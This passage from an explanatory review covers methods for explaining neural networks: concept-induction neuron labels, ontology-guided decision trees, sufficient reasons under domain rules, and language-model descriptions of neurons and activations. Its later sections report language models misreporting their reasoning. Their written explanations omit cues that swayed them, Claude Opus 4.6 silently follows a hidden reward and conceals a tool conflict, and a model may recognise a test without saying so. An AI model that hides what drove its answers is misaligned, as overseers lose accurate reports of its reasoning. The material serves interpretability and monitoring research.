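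They then tested each description on patches they had held back. A description passed if the patches that fitted it activated the neuron significantly more than the others did, and by a wide enough margin. Without ties, that margin means a patch that fits produces the higher activation in at least about two-thirds of random pairings with one that does not.

Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 48,013 reached this test, and 13,164 of those (27.4 per cent) passed. At the significance level used, chance alone would have produced at most about 2,400 passes, so many of these associations are probably real. The pass rate was highest in the middle layers, averaging 40.2 per cent, and fell to 12.0 per cent in the deepest ones. This drop is plausible because deeper layers tend to respond to more complex things than edges and textures.

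The rates say little about how strongly a network depends on the background:

| Collection | Accuracy on patches above chance (percentage points) | Descriptions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

An auditor can't judge whether a network has contextual bias by counting the descriptions that passed. Sugarcane had the highest pass rate, but its network was only moderately biased, judging by how well it did on background patches. The rate for flowers, where there was hardly any bias, was close to the one for WeedCrop. A neuron may respond to a patch's texture with little effect on the network's answer, and a network may rely heavily on a background property that wasn't measured.

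Edge measurements had the highest pass rate, 64.5 per cent, but Dalal and colleagues tested them only in the middle layers, where most measurements did best. They chose which measurements to try at which depth with advice from a language model, Claude Sonnet, and they acknowledge this limitation. Concept induction is supposed to avoid relying on another black box, but here one influenced what the reasoner could find.

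The descriptions are also hard to understand. One interval runs from 0.105 to 0.150 for a filter that responds to patterns with a particular direction and spacing. The reasoner can process this precisely, and an expert in image analysis may find it useful, but a farmer who wants to know why the program mistook her crop for a weed can't use it.

### Whether the network uses what it detects

A correct label shows that a neuron's activity correlates with something in the picture, but not that this activity affected the output. Neuron 1 could respond to every crossing and still have almost no influence on whether the network answers "street". The farm study says that its associations do not establish which features influence decisions, and proposes changing or removing the features to see whether the predictions change.

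In the scene classifier, a developer could set the neuron's activity to zero to see whether the answer changes from "street", and cover the crossing in the image to check that the crossing had activated the neuron. Together, the tests would support an explanation such as "the network answered 'street' partly because it detected a crossing", while the label alone supports only the claim that a neuron that often responds to crossings was active.

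Dalal and colleagues fairly describe their labels as a step towards explaining a network's outputs. They have made real progress on one point over the system that Doran and colleagues proposed, because new pictures can expose a label that does not fit the network. Testing with new pictures, rather than the inference, showed which labels to reject, and it exposed ill-fitting labels for 30 of the 50 neurons.

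### Which labels people prefer

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, tested whether such labels make sense to people. They used 45 pairs of scenes, such as a bakery and an apartment building, with eight photographs of each scene. Each pair had three lists of seven concepts meant to describe what the first group of photographs had and the second lacked. ECII produced one list and GPT-4 another, both from the marked objects alone. People who had looked at the photographs produced the third.

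Participants saw the photographs with two of the lists and chose the one that better described the difference. After Barua and colleagues had excluded those who failed attention checks, 265 people remained:

| Comparison | Preferred list | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human or concept induction | Human | 83% |
| Human or GPT-4 | Human | 69% |
| GPT-4 or concept induction | GPT-4 | 63% |

The human lists beat those from concept induction for 44 of the 45 pairs. An earlier study by Widmer and colleagues, which Barua and colleagues summarize, had found a similar preference of 87 per cent. People in that study also considered induced labels more meaningful than partly random ones.

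For the bakery photographs, concept induction listed "basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall". All of these were in the photographs, but the list didn't include "bakery". GPT-4 named a bakery shop and a pastry display. A hierarchy can contain the fact that bread is a kind of food, but to infer a bakery from bread, cakes and baskets, the reasoner would need a rule about what shops sell, and the two million concepts came without such rules.

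GPT-4 also made mistakes because it was free to go beyond the marked objects. For photographs of a beauty salon, its list included "public transport", possibly because the objects it had received included words such as "trolley car". Concept induction named a hair dryer, a mirror and a swivel chair, and participants chose its list 66 times and GPT-4's 22 times. Concept induction beat GPT-4 for 12 of the 45 pairs.

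These preferences are weak evidence about understanding, because nobody had to use the labels for anything. They also concern photographs that the researchers had grouped by scene, not by what activated a neuron, so a list that describes a bakery well may still be wrong about a neuron. The 2024 comparison did test labels on neurons, but it didn't test whether people understood them. A better experiment would show people a neuron's label and two new photographs, and ask which photograph activates the neuron more strongly. They could do well only if the label was both true of the neuron and clear to them.

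## Using background knowledge to shorten explanations

A loan applicant whom a bank has refused needs an explanation of the decision, not of what a neuron responds to, but a faithful explanation may be too long for her to use. Background knowledge could ease this conflict between fidelity and comprehensibility in at least two ways. A program can use it to choose terms that people find easier, or to leave out conditions that follow from others.

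### Trees that prefer general concepts

TREPAN explains a neural network by fitting a decision tree to its outputs. In *Trepan Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde, Besold and colleagues (2020) used an ontology to change which questions appear in the tree. They expected questions with general concepts to make a tree easier to understand, because people are more familiar with these than with specialized ones. Besold had earlier called for systems with a reasoner in the 2017 position paper.

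The ontology gives each feature a score for how general it is:

generality = log (number of concepts at or below the feature) ÷ log (number of concepts in the ontology)

The count includes the feature itself and the "empty" concept, which logicians place below all others. In a sample ontology with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has nothing else below it, so its count is 2 and its generality is 0.27. "Gender" also has "male" and "female" below it, so its count is 4 and its generality is 0.54.

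TREPAN normally chooses the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one whose answer most reduces the uncertainty about the network's output. Trepan Reloaded multiplies the two numbers:

adjusted gain = generality × information gain

Suppose a question about marriage has a gain of 0.15 and a generality of 0.27, while a question about gender has a gain of 0.10 and a generality of 0.54. Their adjusted gains are about 0.04 and 0.05, so the tree will use the question about gender, although the question about marriage better separates the applicants the network approves from those it refuses.

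One of the published loan trees begins with gender, partly because the ontology treats gender as more abstract than being married or self-employed. An auditor who saw this tree might assume from gender's position that it mattered most to the network.

Features that are missing from the ontology get an adjusted gain of 0, so the tree never uses them. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so a customer whom the network had refused because of her credit history could not have learned the reason from the tree.

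### What happened to fidelity and size

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested the method on two small neural networks. One predicted whether an applicant would get a loan, and the other whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes for each subject. Their measure of complexity combines the number of leaves in a tree with the number of branches that lead to them:

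| | Loans | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, TREPAN | 92.75% | 89.25% |
| Fidelity, Trepan Reloaded | 92.64% | 88.17% |
| Complexity, TREPAN | 2.89 | 3.56 |
| Complexity, Trepan Reloaded | 2.63 | 3.46 |

Using the ontology lowered fidelity by about one percentage point for heart disease and hardly at all for loans, even though the loan trees could not use credit history. The network may have made little use of credit history, or other features may have provided similar information. The trees became only slightly simpler, so any large gain in understanding would have to come from the choice of questions.

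### The user study

Confalonieri and colleagues recruited 63 volunteers from students, friends and acquaintances. Of these, 34 saw the loan trees and 29 saw the heart disease trees. Each person worked with six trees, one of each of three sizes from each of the two programs, without knowing which program had produced them. The largest trees had 21 to 30 questions.

Participants did three tasks with right and wrong answers. In the *classification* task, they read a description of a person and used the tree to find the outcome. In the *inspection* task, they judged statements such as "You are female; your level of education can affect the decision outcome". In the *empowerment* task, they read about someone the tree would refuse, for example a man with three children, and said what that person could do to change the result.

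| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Seconds, TREPAN | Seconds, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

Participants were also more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them as easier to understand. They answered more slowly and less accurately when trees were more complex, but the ontology's advantage remained after Confalonieri and colleagues allowed for complexity. For the empowerment task, the statistical analysis supported the gain in accuracy only for loans.

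These are large improvements, and the study measured what people could do as well as what they liked. However, it scored their answers against the tree, while the network's output determines who is accepted, so an applicant who follows the tree may still be refused.

Averaged over the two subjects, the TREPAN trees agreed with the networks 91.0 per cent of the time and the Trepan Reloaded trees 90.4 per cent. If people's mistakes in reading a tree are unrelated to the tree's own mistakes, a user would predict the network correctly in about 80 per cent of cases with TREPAN and 86 per cent with Trepan Reloaded. On this rough estimate, the Trepan Reloaded trees gain much more from being easier to read than they lose in fidelity.

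It is less certain that generality was the reason, because Trepan Reloaded also had fewer features to choose from, and the study had no third set of trees that left out the same features without using the generality score. More general features also don't always help. "Physical object" is more general than "person", but a question about physical objects would be useless in a loan tree. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since 28 had doctorates and 47 already knew something about decision trees.

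Trepan Reloaded uses very little of what a knowledge base can offer. It uses the ontology to rank features, but does not derive any facts about loans or hearts from it. The study therefore gives good support for using an ontology to choose the terms of an explanation, but little evidence about explanations that a reasoner derives.

### Grouping variables that belong together

Correlated variables cause another problem for surrogate trees. If male and female unemployment rise and fall together, a tree may use one and ignore the other more or less by chance. A reader could then conclude that the model uses only male unemployment. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues call this a "false sense of simplicity" in *Concept Tree* (2019).

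Their program, another version of TREPAN, sorts the variables into groups called concepts, and each question in the tree may combine variables from only one group. An expert can define the groups, or a program can form them from variables whose correlation is at least 0.9.

Renard and colleagues tried both on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. The model to be explained was a random forest, which combined the votes of 200 decision trees to predict whether unemployment would fall. The expert groups came from the data's documentation and included the labour market, housing and prices.

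| Conditions combined in each question | Fidelity, expert groups | Fidelity, automatic groups | Fidelity, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 71% | 74% |
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| 5 | 73% | 71% | 71% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much, because fidelity varied by several percentage points between repetitions. With one condition per question, the expert groups did worst, probably because the program can use each group only once on any path through the tree, which limited each path to one simple question about the labour market.

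The automatic groups did make some relationships easier to see. TREPAN's first three questions contained nine variables, eight of them about the labour market, but the tree did not show that those eight were related. One branch used the growth in civilian employment, and another used the growth in employees outside farming. The groups put these two variables together, which suggests that they are interchangeable.

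Renard and colleagues conclude that the grouped trees are significantly easier to interpret, but they relied on the judgment of economic experts and did not test the trees with users. A grouped question contains as much information as an ungrouped one, so grouping organizes the explanation without shortening it. The automatic version needed no supplied knowledge.

### Leaving out what the domain guarantees

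Logic offers a way to shorten an explanation and prove that nothing has been lost. The method uses *sufficient reasons*, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision whatever values the other features take. One decision can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths.

Suppose a bank's model approves applicants if they have a mortgage (A) and own a home (B), and refuses everyone else. The bank also assumes that anyone with a mortgage owns a home, so A implies B. There are four combinations:

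| Has a mortgage (A) | Owns a home (B) | Model's decision | Possible under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve | Yes |
| Yes | No | Refuse | No |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Yes |
| No | No | Refuse | Yes |

Without the rule, the reason for an approval is "she has a mortgage and owns a home". The mortgage alone is not enough, because the model refuses the applicant in the second row, who has a mortgage but doesn't own a home. If the rule holds, there are no such applicants, so the model approves everyone with a mortgage and "she has a mortgage" is a sufficient reason.

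A reasoner can find a sufficient reason by testing one feature at a time:

1. It starts with all the features of the case.
2. It sets one feature free and searches for an input that matches the remaining features but gets a different decision.
3. If no such input exists, it drops the feature. Otherwise it puts the feature back.
4. It does the same with each of the other features.

Background knowledge affects only the search in step 2, where the reasoner has to ignore inputs that break a rule. The reasoner therefore finds fewer counterexamples and can drop more features from the explanation.

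Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that using rules about which inputs are possible never makes the shortest reason longer. A set of features that guarantees a decision for all inputs also guarantees it for the possible ones. The reasoner can then keep the set as it is or remove any features that the rules make unnecessary.

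They also show that existing programs can find these shorter explanations if one first alters the model to accept every impossible input. In the mortgage example, the altered model approves the applicants in the first two rows, so the mortgage alone is enough to explain an approval. Having the model reject impossible inputs instead produces the longest reasons, because the explanation then has to include whatever is needed to establish that the input is possible.

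### Shorter reasons are not always better ones

Gorji and Rubin tried their method on a decision tree that predicted how well patients would recover from a head injury, using data on 6,945 patients. The original reason for one favourable prediction contained four conditions, two of which were that the patient was not in the sixth age band and not in the seventh. Once the reasoner had the rule that every patient belongs to exactly one age band, it could replace both with the single condition that the patient was in the first band.

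The new reason is shorter but covers fewer people. For example, a patient in the third age band satisfies the original age conditions but not the new one. Gorji and Rubin therefore keep both reasons.

Additional knowledge can also increase the number of reasons to choose from. The second example was a model that judged whether X had won a finished game of noughts and crosses. For a board with three Xs along the top, the model's decision had eight sufficient reasons. The rule that no square can hold both an X and an O raised the number to 11, and the rules about taking turns raised it to 46.

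One of the 46 reasons does not mention the three Xs. It is that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and O has the bottom-right corner. On such a board O cannot have completed a line, and a game with empty squares is not a draw, so if the game is over, X must have won. The reason is valid, but most people would rather hear about the top row. Gorji and Rubin offer no method for choosing between reasons, and say that choosing would require further assumptions about users' preferences.

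### Learning the rules from data

Gorji and Rubin supplied the rules in their examples, but Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) used a program to find rules in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. For each feature, the program looks for short rules that predict its value from the other features and have no exceptions in the training data. In US census data, for example, it might find that every husband is married.

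Yu and colleagues compared the shortest reasons with and without these rules for three kinds of model. The first was a decision list. The second combined the scores of many small decision trees, and the third was a simplified type of neural network. The table gives the average number of features in the shortest reason for four of their data sets:

| Data | Decision list | Combined trees | Neural network |
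|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 7.5 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 2.8 | 7.5 to 3.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5.7 to 3.7 | 3.9 to 3.1 | 4.4 to 2.8 |
| Lending | 5.3 to 4.3 | 2.0 to 1.8 | 4.4 to 2.5 |
| Reoffending (another collection) | 9.5 to 5.6 | 6.0 to 4.0 | 7.0 to 4.0 |

In the most extreme case reported for the neural networks, the rules cut a reason from 17 features to two. A person can keep three or four conditions in mind much more easily than seven or eight, so these reductions could matter in practice.

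By contrast, background knowledge lengthens explanations of how to get a different decision. For the combined trees on the lending data, the average number of features that would have to change rose from 1.0 to 2.0. The shorter explanations had relied on impossible combinations of features. For example, one might change an unmarried man's marital status but leave his place in the household the same. The longer explanations change both, so they at least describe someone who could exist.

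The rules cut the reasoner's average time to find a reason for a neural network's decision from 196 milliseconds to 152. For combined trees, the time barely changed, going from 80 milliseconds to 82. Extracting the rules took under 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 versions of the data sets and less than 50 minutes for the others.

But the models were small. The largest neural networks had 122 units in their hidden layers, while networks that classify photographs can have millions of parameters. For networks that large, the reasoner may have to explain a surrogate model instead.

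Yu and colleagues also used the reasoner to check the post-hoc methods LIME and SHAP. They tested whether the features that each method counted in favour of a decision were enough to guarantee it. For neural networks, adding the rules raised the pass rate from 58.9 to 95.0 per cent for SHAP and from 8.2 to 47.9 per cent for LIME. Many apparent failures thus depended on inputs that the rules exclude. However, the explanations that passed were usually much longer than necessary.

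### When an input breaks the rule

The short reason in the mortgage example is accurate for all applicants who fit the rule, but only for them. Suppose a woman has taken out a mortgage jointly with her son, but only he owns the flat and she rents elsewhere. She has a mortgage but owns no home, so the model refuses her. Anyone who had learned that a mortgage was enough would have expected an approval, whereas the longer reason would have let them predict the refusal.

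If 2 in every 100 mortgage holders are in her position, the short reason is right about 98 per cent of the people it covers. Background knowledge shortens an explanation without reducing its fidelity only when that knowledge is true of the inputs. Some rules are true by definition, such as the rule that a patient belongs to one age band, but rules about mortgages or marriages usually have exceptions.

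The same applies to rules learned from data. Yu and colleagues' program found nearly 2,000 rules per data set, and on average each rule held for about 99 per cent of the cases set aside for testing. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a new case would break an average of about 20 rules, although a few unusual people might account for most of these violations.

Most explanations use only some of the rules, and Yu and colleagues provide a way to identify which ones. Their program removes each rule in turn, checks whether the short reason still holds, and keeps the rule if it doesn't. A bank could print the remaining rules under the reason, for example "this assumes that people with mortgages own their homes", and the woman who rents could then see that the reason does not apply to her.

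The method also requires the person whose decision it explains to satisfy the rules. A program could check this first and give the longer reason to anyone who does not. The danger is that auditors and future applicants are likely to apply one person's explanation to someone else.

### What the short reason leaves out

Even if nobody breaks a rule, a short reason can conceal what the model looks at. Yu and colleagues give an example with a decision list that predicts income:

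- If the person is married, predict a high income.
- Otherwise, if the person is a man but not a husband, predict a low income.
- Otherwise, predict a high income.

The model predicts a low income for a separated man who does not live in a family. The full reason is his marital status, his place in the household and his sex. Yu and colleagues add the rule that men who live outside a family are separated. The reasoner can then leave his marital status out of the reason, although it is the first thing the model checks.

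The short reason predicts the model's output correctly for everyone who obeys the rule. But it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model used marital status. She would need the full reason, or at least the list of rules used to shorten it.

These results support the weaker claim that background knowledge can improve an explanation. But for a small model with familiar features, exact reasons may be short enough without background knowledge. On the lending data, for example, the shortest reasons for the combined trees averaged only two features before Yu and colleagues added any rules.

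### Whether short reasons help people

Neither Gorji and Rubin nor Yu and colleagues tested their reasons on users. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and write that shorter reasons are "presumably easier to interpret by humans". The Trepan Reloaded study gives this some indirect support, since people did better with simpler trees. But a tree is a different kind of explanation, and the simpler trees did not depend on rules the reader had to know.

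A short reason could be harder to use for someone who does not share the knowledge behind it. A reader who knows that a mortgage normally implies a home can work out why the bank did not mention the home. Another reader may think that owning a home does not affect the decision. She may then sell her house to her daughter while still paying off the mortgage, and be surprised when the model rejects her next application.

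## Language models in place of the knowledge base and the reasoner

A large language model has much of the knowledge that the reader of a short explanation may lack. If a loan applicant asks a model why the bank's explanation mentions her mortgage but not her home, it can probably answer that people with mortgages usually own homes. It learned this from ordinary text, so nobody had to write it into an ontology. It can also write an argument from the facts of a case to a decision, which is what Doran and colleagues wanted a reasoner to do. But its knowledge is spread over its parameters, so nobody can look up a statement there and dispute it, and no fixed rules guarantee that each step of its argument follows from the one before.

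Researchers use language models both to describe the parts of other networks and to explain their own answers.

### How a language model describes a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model:

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts of text that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
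2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other excerpts, and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each word.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the actual responses.

Suppose a neuron's responses to the five words "See you on Wednesday evening" are 0, 0, 0, 9 and 0, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0. The correlation is 1, because the predictions have the right pattern even though the 8 is slightly too low. If the neuron also responded to "evening" with a 9, the correlation would drop to 0.61.

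OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring description captures only a correlation, so it may fail on other kinds of text. The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron and leave out its effect on the output.

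### What the scores missed

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to only 64 per cent of the things its description covered, and the description covered half of the things the neuron responded to. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

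The original scores were high because they came from ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The mistaken inclusion of 2001 can lower the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of this is about 0.5 per cent.

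Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2's output. GPT-2 can complete a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron described as responding to years really represents the year, replacing its activity with its activity for a different year should change the answer. They found that such replacements had little or no effect. This may be because the network spreads the year over many neurons, so no single one determines the answer.

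The formula for the score matters too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. They test it on six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Share of activating pictures it fits | Share of pictures it fits that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
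| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Only the overlap singles out "pet". The first measure is just as high for "animal", which is too general, and the second is just as high for "dog", which is too narrow. A common way to evaluate descriptions is to show people the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits, which amounts to using only the first measure.

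Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct descriptions artificially too narrow or too general and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including correlation. But correlation failed when they calculated it from a mixture of top and random excerpts, as Bills and colleagues had done.

### Recent tests of automatic descriptions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now describe the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reproduce the activity of one layer of the original model, using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compared 100 such units from a Claude model with 100 of that model's neurons. Another Claude model described each unit and neuron, then predicted its activity from the description.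 The predictions were significantly better for the autoencoder's units.

However, a good description of a unit does not show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. These models can't do anything useful, but in many settings the descriptions of their units scored about as well as those for trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve simple patterns in the text. For example, a unit might respond to every occurrence of a single word, and a description naming that word would be perfectly accurate.

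Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the unit. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same units repeatedly and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows how reliable the scores were for two methods. Simulation is the word-by-word prediction that Bills and colleagues used, and in detection a language model only has to judge which excerpts activate the unit. A value of 1 means that the scores differ only because the units do, and a value around 0 means that a unit's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next. The first figure in each cell is for a small language model, Pythia-160M, and the second is for a larger one, Apertus-8B:

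| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| The language model that wrote it | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| The random choice of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |

Doran and colleagues worried about the choice of writer. It did affect the scores, especially in simulation, but the choice of excerpts affected them far more. Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a unit can respond to computer code but not to encyclopedia articles. But the scores were also unstable between two general collections of web pages, and a new random choice of excerpts from the same collection should hardly affect them.

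Some tests can be passed without reading the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a test stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for such descriptions. A language model sees a short excerpt with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Most of the excerpts that activated a unit were 17 words or word fragments long, with the strongest response in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the ninth word was marked had an accuracy of 97.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models. However, Chen had to reconstruct which words had been marked. Under a more cautious assumption about the marking, the rule scored 88.0 per cent, not clearly better than the language models.

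Chen then cut new excerpts at random places so that a word's position no longer revealed the answer. On these, the correlation between one scorer's predictions and the actual responses averaged 0.331 over 49 units. When Chen shuffled the descriptions so that each unit had the wrong one, the correlation fell to 0.013. The descriptions therefore contained information about the units, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

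### A language model's reasons for its own answers

Most people who get an explanation from a language model have asked it to explain its own answer. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) examines GPT-4's answers to 200 requests, ranging from sums to lists of suggestions. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers. Of these explanations, 79 picked out contributing factors and 86 used examples or other illustrations, both of which are typical of human explanations. Two raters never agreed that an explanation was misleading.

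The raters judged whether an explanation misled them about the subject, not whether it described how GPT-4 had reached its answer. In one of Kunz and Kuhlmann's examples, someone explains that 12 divided by 4 is 3 by describing a pizza with 12 slices and four guests. The listener understands the answer, but the speaker probably didn't think of a pizza to work it out.

Researchers can test the second kind of accuracy by asking the same question with and without a hint in the input. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, so a complete account of the model's reasons would mention the hint. This test doesn't require understanding the model's parameters. Kunz and Kuhlmann report that Turpin and colleagues used prompts with superficial cues that affected the model's answers, and that the explanations never mentioned these cues. Such a cue might be that the right answer to every sample question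 is option A.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of omission in Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. They asked it for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave an odd number. When they added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. They warn that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, so the result shows that such omissions can happen in a recent model, but not how common they are.

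Researchers can test only for hints they have thought of, so a model that mentions the hint might still leave out another influence. Developers also treat the written reasoning as incomplete. The same Anthropic researchers, for example, wrote in 2026 that a model could recognize that it is being tested without saying so.

### Putting a model's internal activity into words

Researchers can instead train a language model to describe the internal activity of the model being explained. Models have some of this ability even without such training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found that models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have inserted into their activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about such activity, for example whether the text that produced it is positive. This training requires questions whose answers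 researchers already know.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this requirement with what they call a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model they want to explain:

1. The first copy receives the activity of one layer at one word, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The second copy reads only this text and tries to reproduce the numbers.
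3. Training rewards the first copy for texts from which the second can reproduce the numbers more accurately.

The measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always gives the average activity and 1 for a perfect reproduction. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. The texts also became more useful for predicting things the researchers could check, although some gains were small. On one classification task, for example, the result rose from 83 to 86 per cent during training.

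The method has helped researchers find real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts about its activity mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user were a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Unlike the model's own account, the texts about its activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

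However, the texts also contained many false statements about what the model had been reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. General statements about the topic were more reliable than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for their themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

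Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal causes the problem. Training rewards a text only for identifying the right activity, and a text can contain enough information to do that without describing the activity correctly, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released system. The judge was the second copy, which had learned to turn texts into activity. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons between a text about the activity in question and a text about activity from a different conversation. When the rival text was the same except for one false claim, it chose the original only 60.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with just 35 comparisons the difference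 could be due to chance.

Denamganaï assumed that the original texts were true, but some may not have been, which would make the second task look harder than it is. If the result holds for other systems, though, a person would probably do worse than the judge, which could compare each text with the actual activity. Someone reading a fluent text about a model's reasons could then rely on its subject but not on its details, and a dispute about a loan or a diagnosis usually depends on details.

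### One opaque system explaining another

The obvious objection to all these methods is that the explainer is as hard to understand as the system it explains. Someone who distrusts a bank's neural network because nobody can follow its calculations has no better reason to trust a language model's account of them. The account may be plausible but unfaithful, and the language model may have added its own biases. Šekrst and Geld therefore conclude that natural language autoencoders bring back the problem they were meant to solve.

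People can test a description of a neuron the same way whether it came from GPT-4, a person or a reasoner with two million concepts. To check whether a neuron responds to days of the week, a researcher can run sentences containing "Thursday" through the network and see whether the neuron activates. When Dalal and colleagues ran a similar test on labels for a scene classifier's neurons, GPT-4's labels passed for more neurons than those from concept induction.

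This reply is convincing only if the test is independent of the explainer. In the procedure of Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it could have interpreted its own wording in a way that nobody else would. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces this risk by having two language models from different companies test each other's descriptions, though both models may still misinterpret some descriptions in the same way. Huang and colleagues went further. They used a language model to write test sentences, but they checked these by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid, and tested the descriptions against the neuron's actual responses.

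The best tests also change the network's activity. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers thought the model first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which it probably would not have done if their explanation had been wrong. But such experiments take a lot of work for each prompt, which is why researchers are interested in automatic descriptions.

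Even a successful change can fit more than one explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that texts about Opus 4.6's activity often mentioned a test when the model was being tested, and less often when the researchers made the situation more realistic. They conclude that the method can detect the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activity might only reflect how artificial the prompt looks, which would also decrease when the situation was more realistic. Deciding between the two explanations would require prompts that look artificial but are not tests, or tests that do not look artificial.

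These results weaken the claim that an explanation needs an explicit knowledge base. Language models can describe parts of a network in words people understand, and some of the descriptions pass tests of accuracy. The model still needs knowledge to write them, since GPT-4 could not have written "days of the week" without learning what Tuesday and Friday have in common, but that knowledge does not have to be stored as statements that someone can look up.

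A language model does not provide the consistency that Doran and colleagues hoped for. The natural language autoencoder chooses its words partly at random, so the same activity can produce a different text each time. Developers can remove this variation by always taking the most probable next word, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, but two language models will still write different descriptions. The difference may be harmless if both pass the same strict test, but if nobody tests them, the user depends on the developer's choice of language model instead of on an analyst.

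### Checking the text against explicit knowledge

A developer could also combine the two approaches by letting a language model write the explanation and using explicit knowledge to control or check it. Naveed and colleagues did something like this when they gave ChatGPT the shoppers' own criteria for spotting fake reviews to guide its explanations. They thought free text might otherwise overlook important cues or persuade people without helping them understand. But no program checked whether the explanations were true.

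A program could do some of this checking with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. Suppose a language model is used to explain why a bank's model refused an applicant. The explanation is that she had missed two payments, and that missed payments are a sign of future default. The link between missed payments and default is a claim about the world, so a program could look for it in a knowledge graph about lending. The reason for the refusal is a claim about the bank's model, so someone has to check it by removing the missed payments from the application and running that model again.

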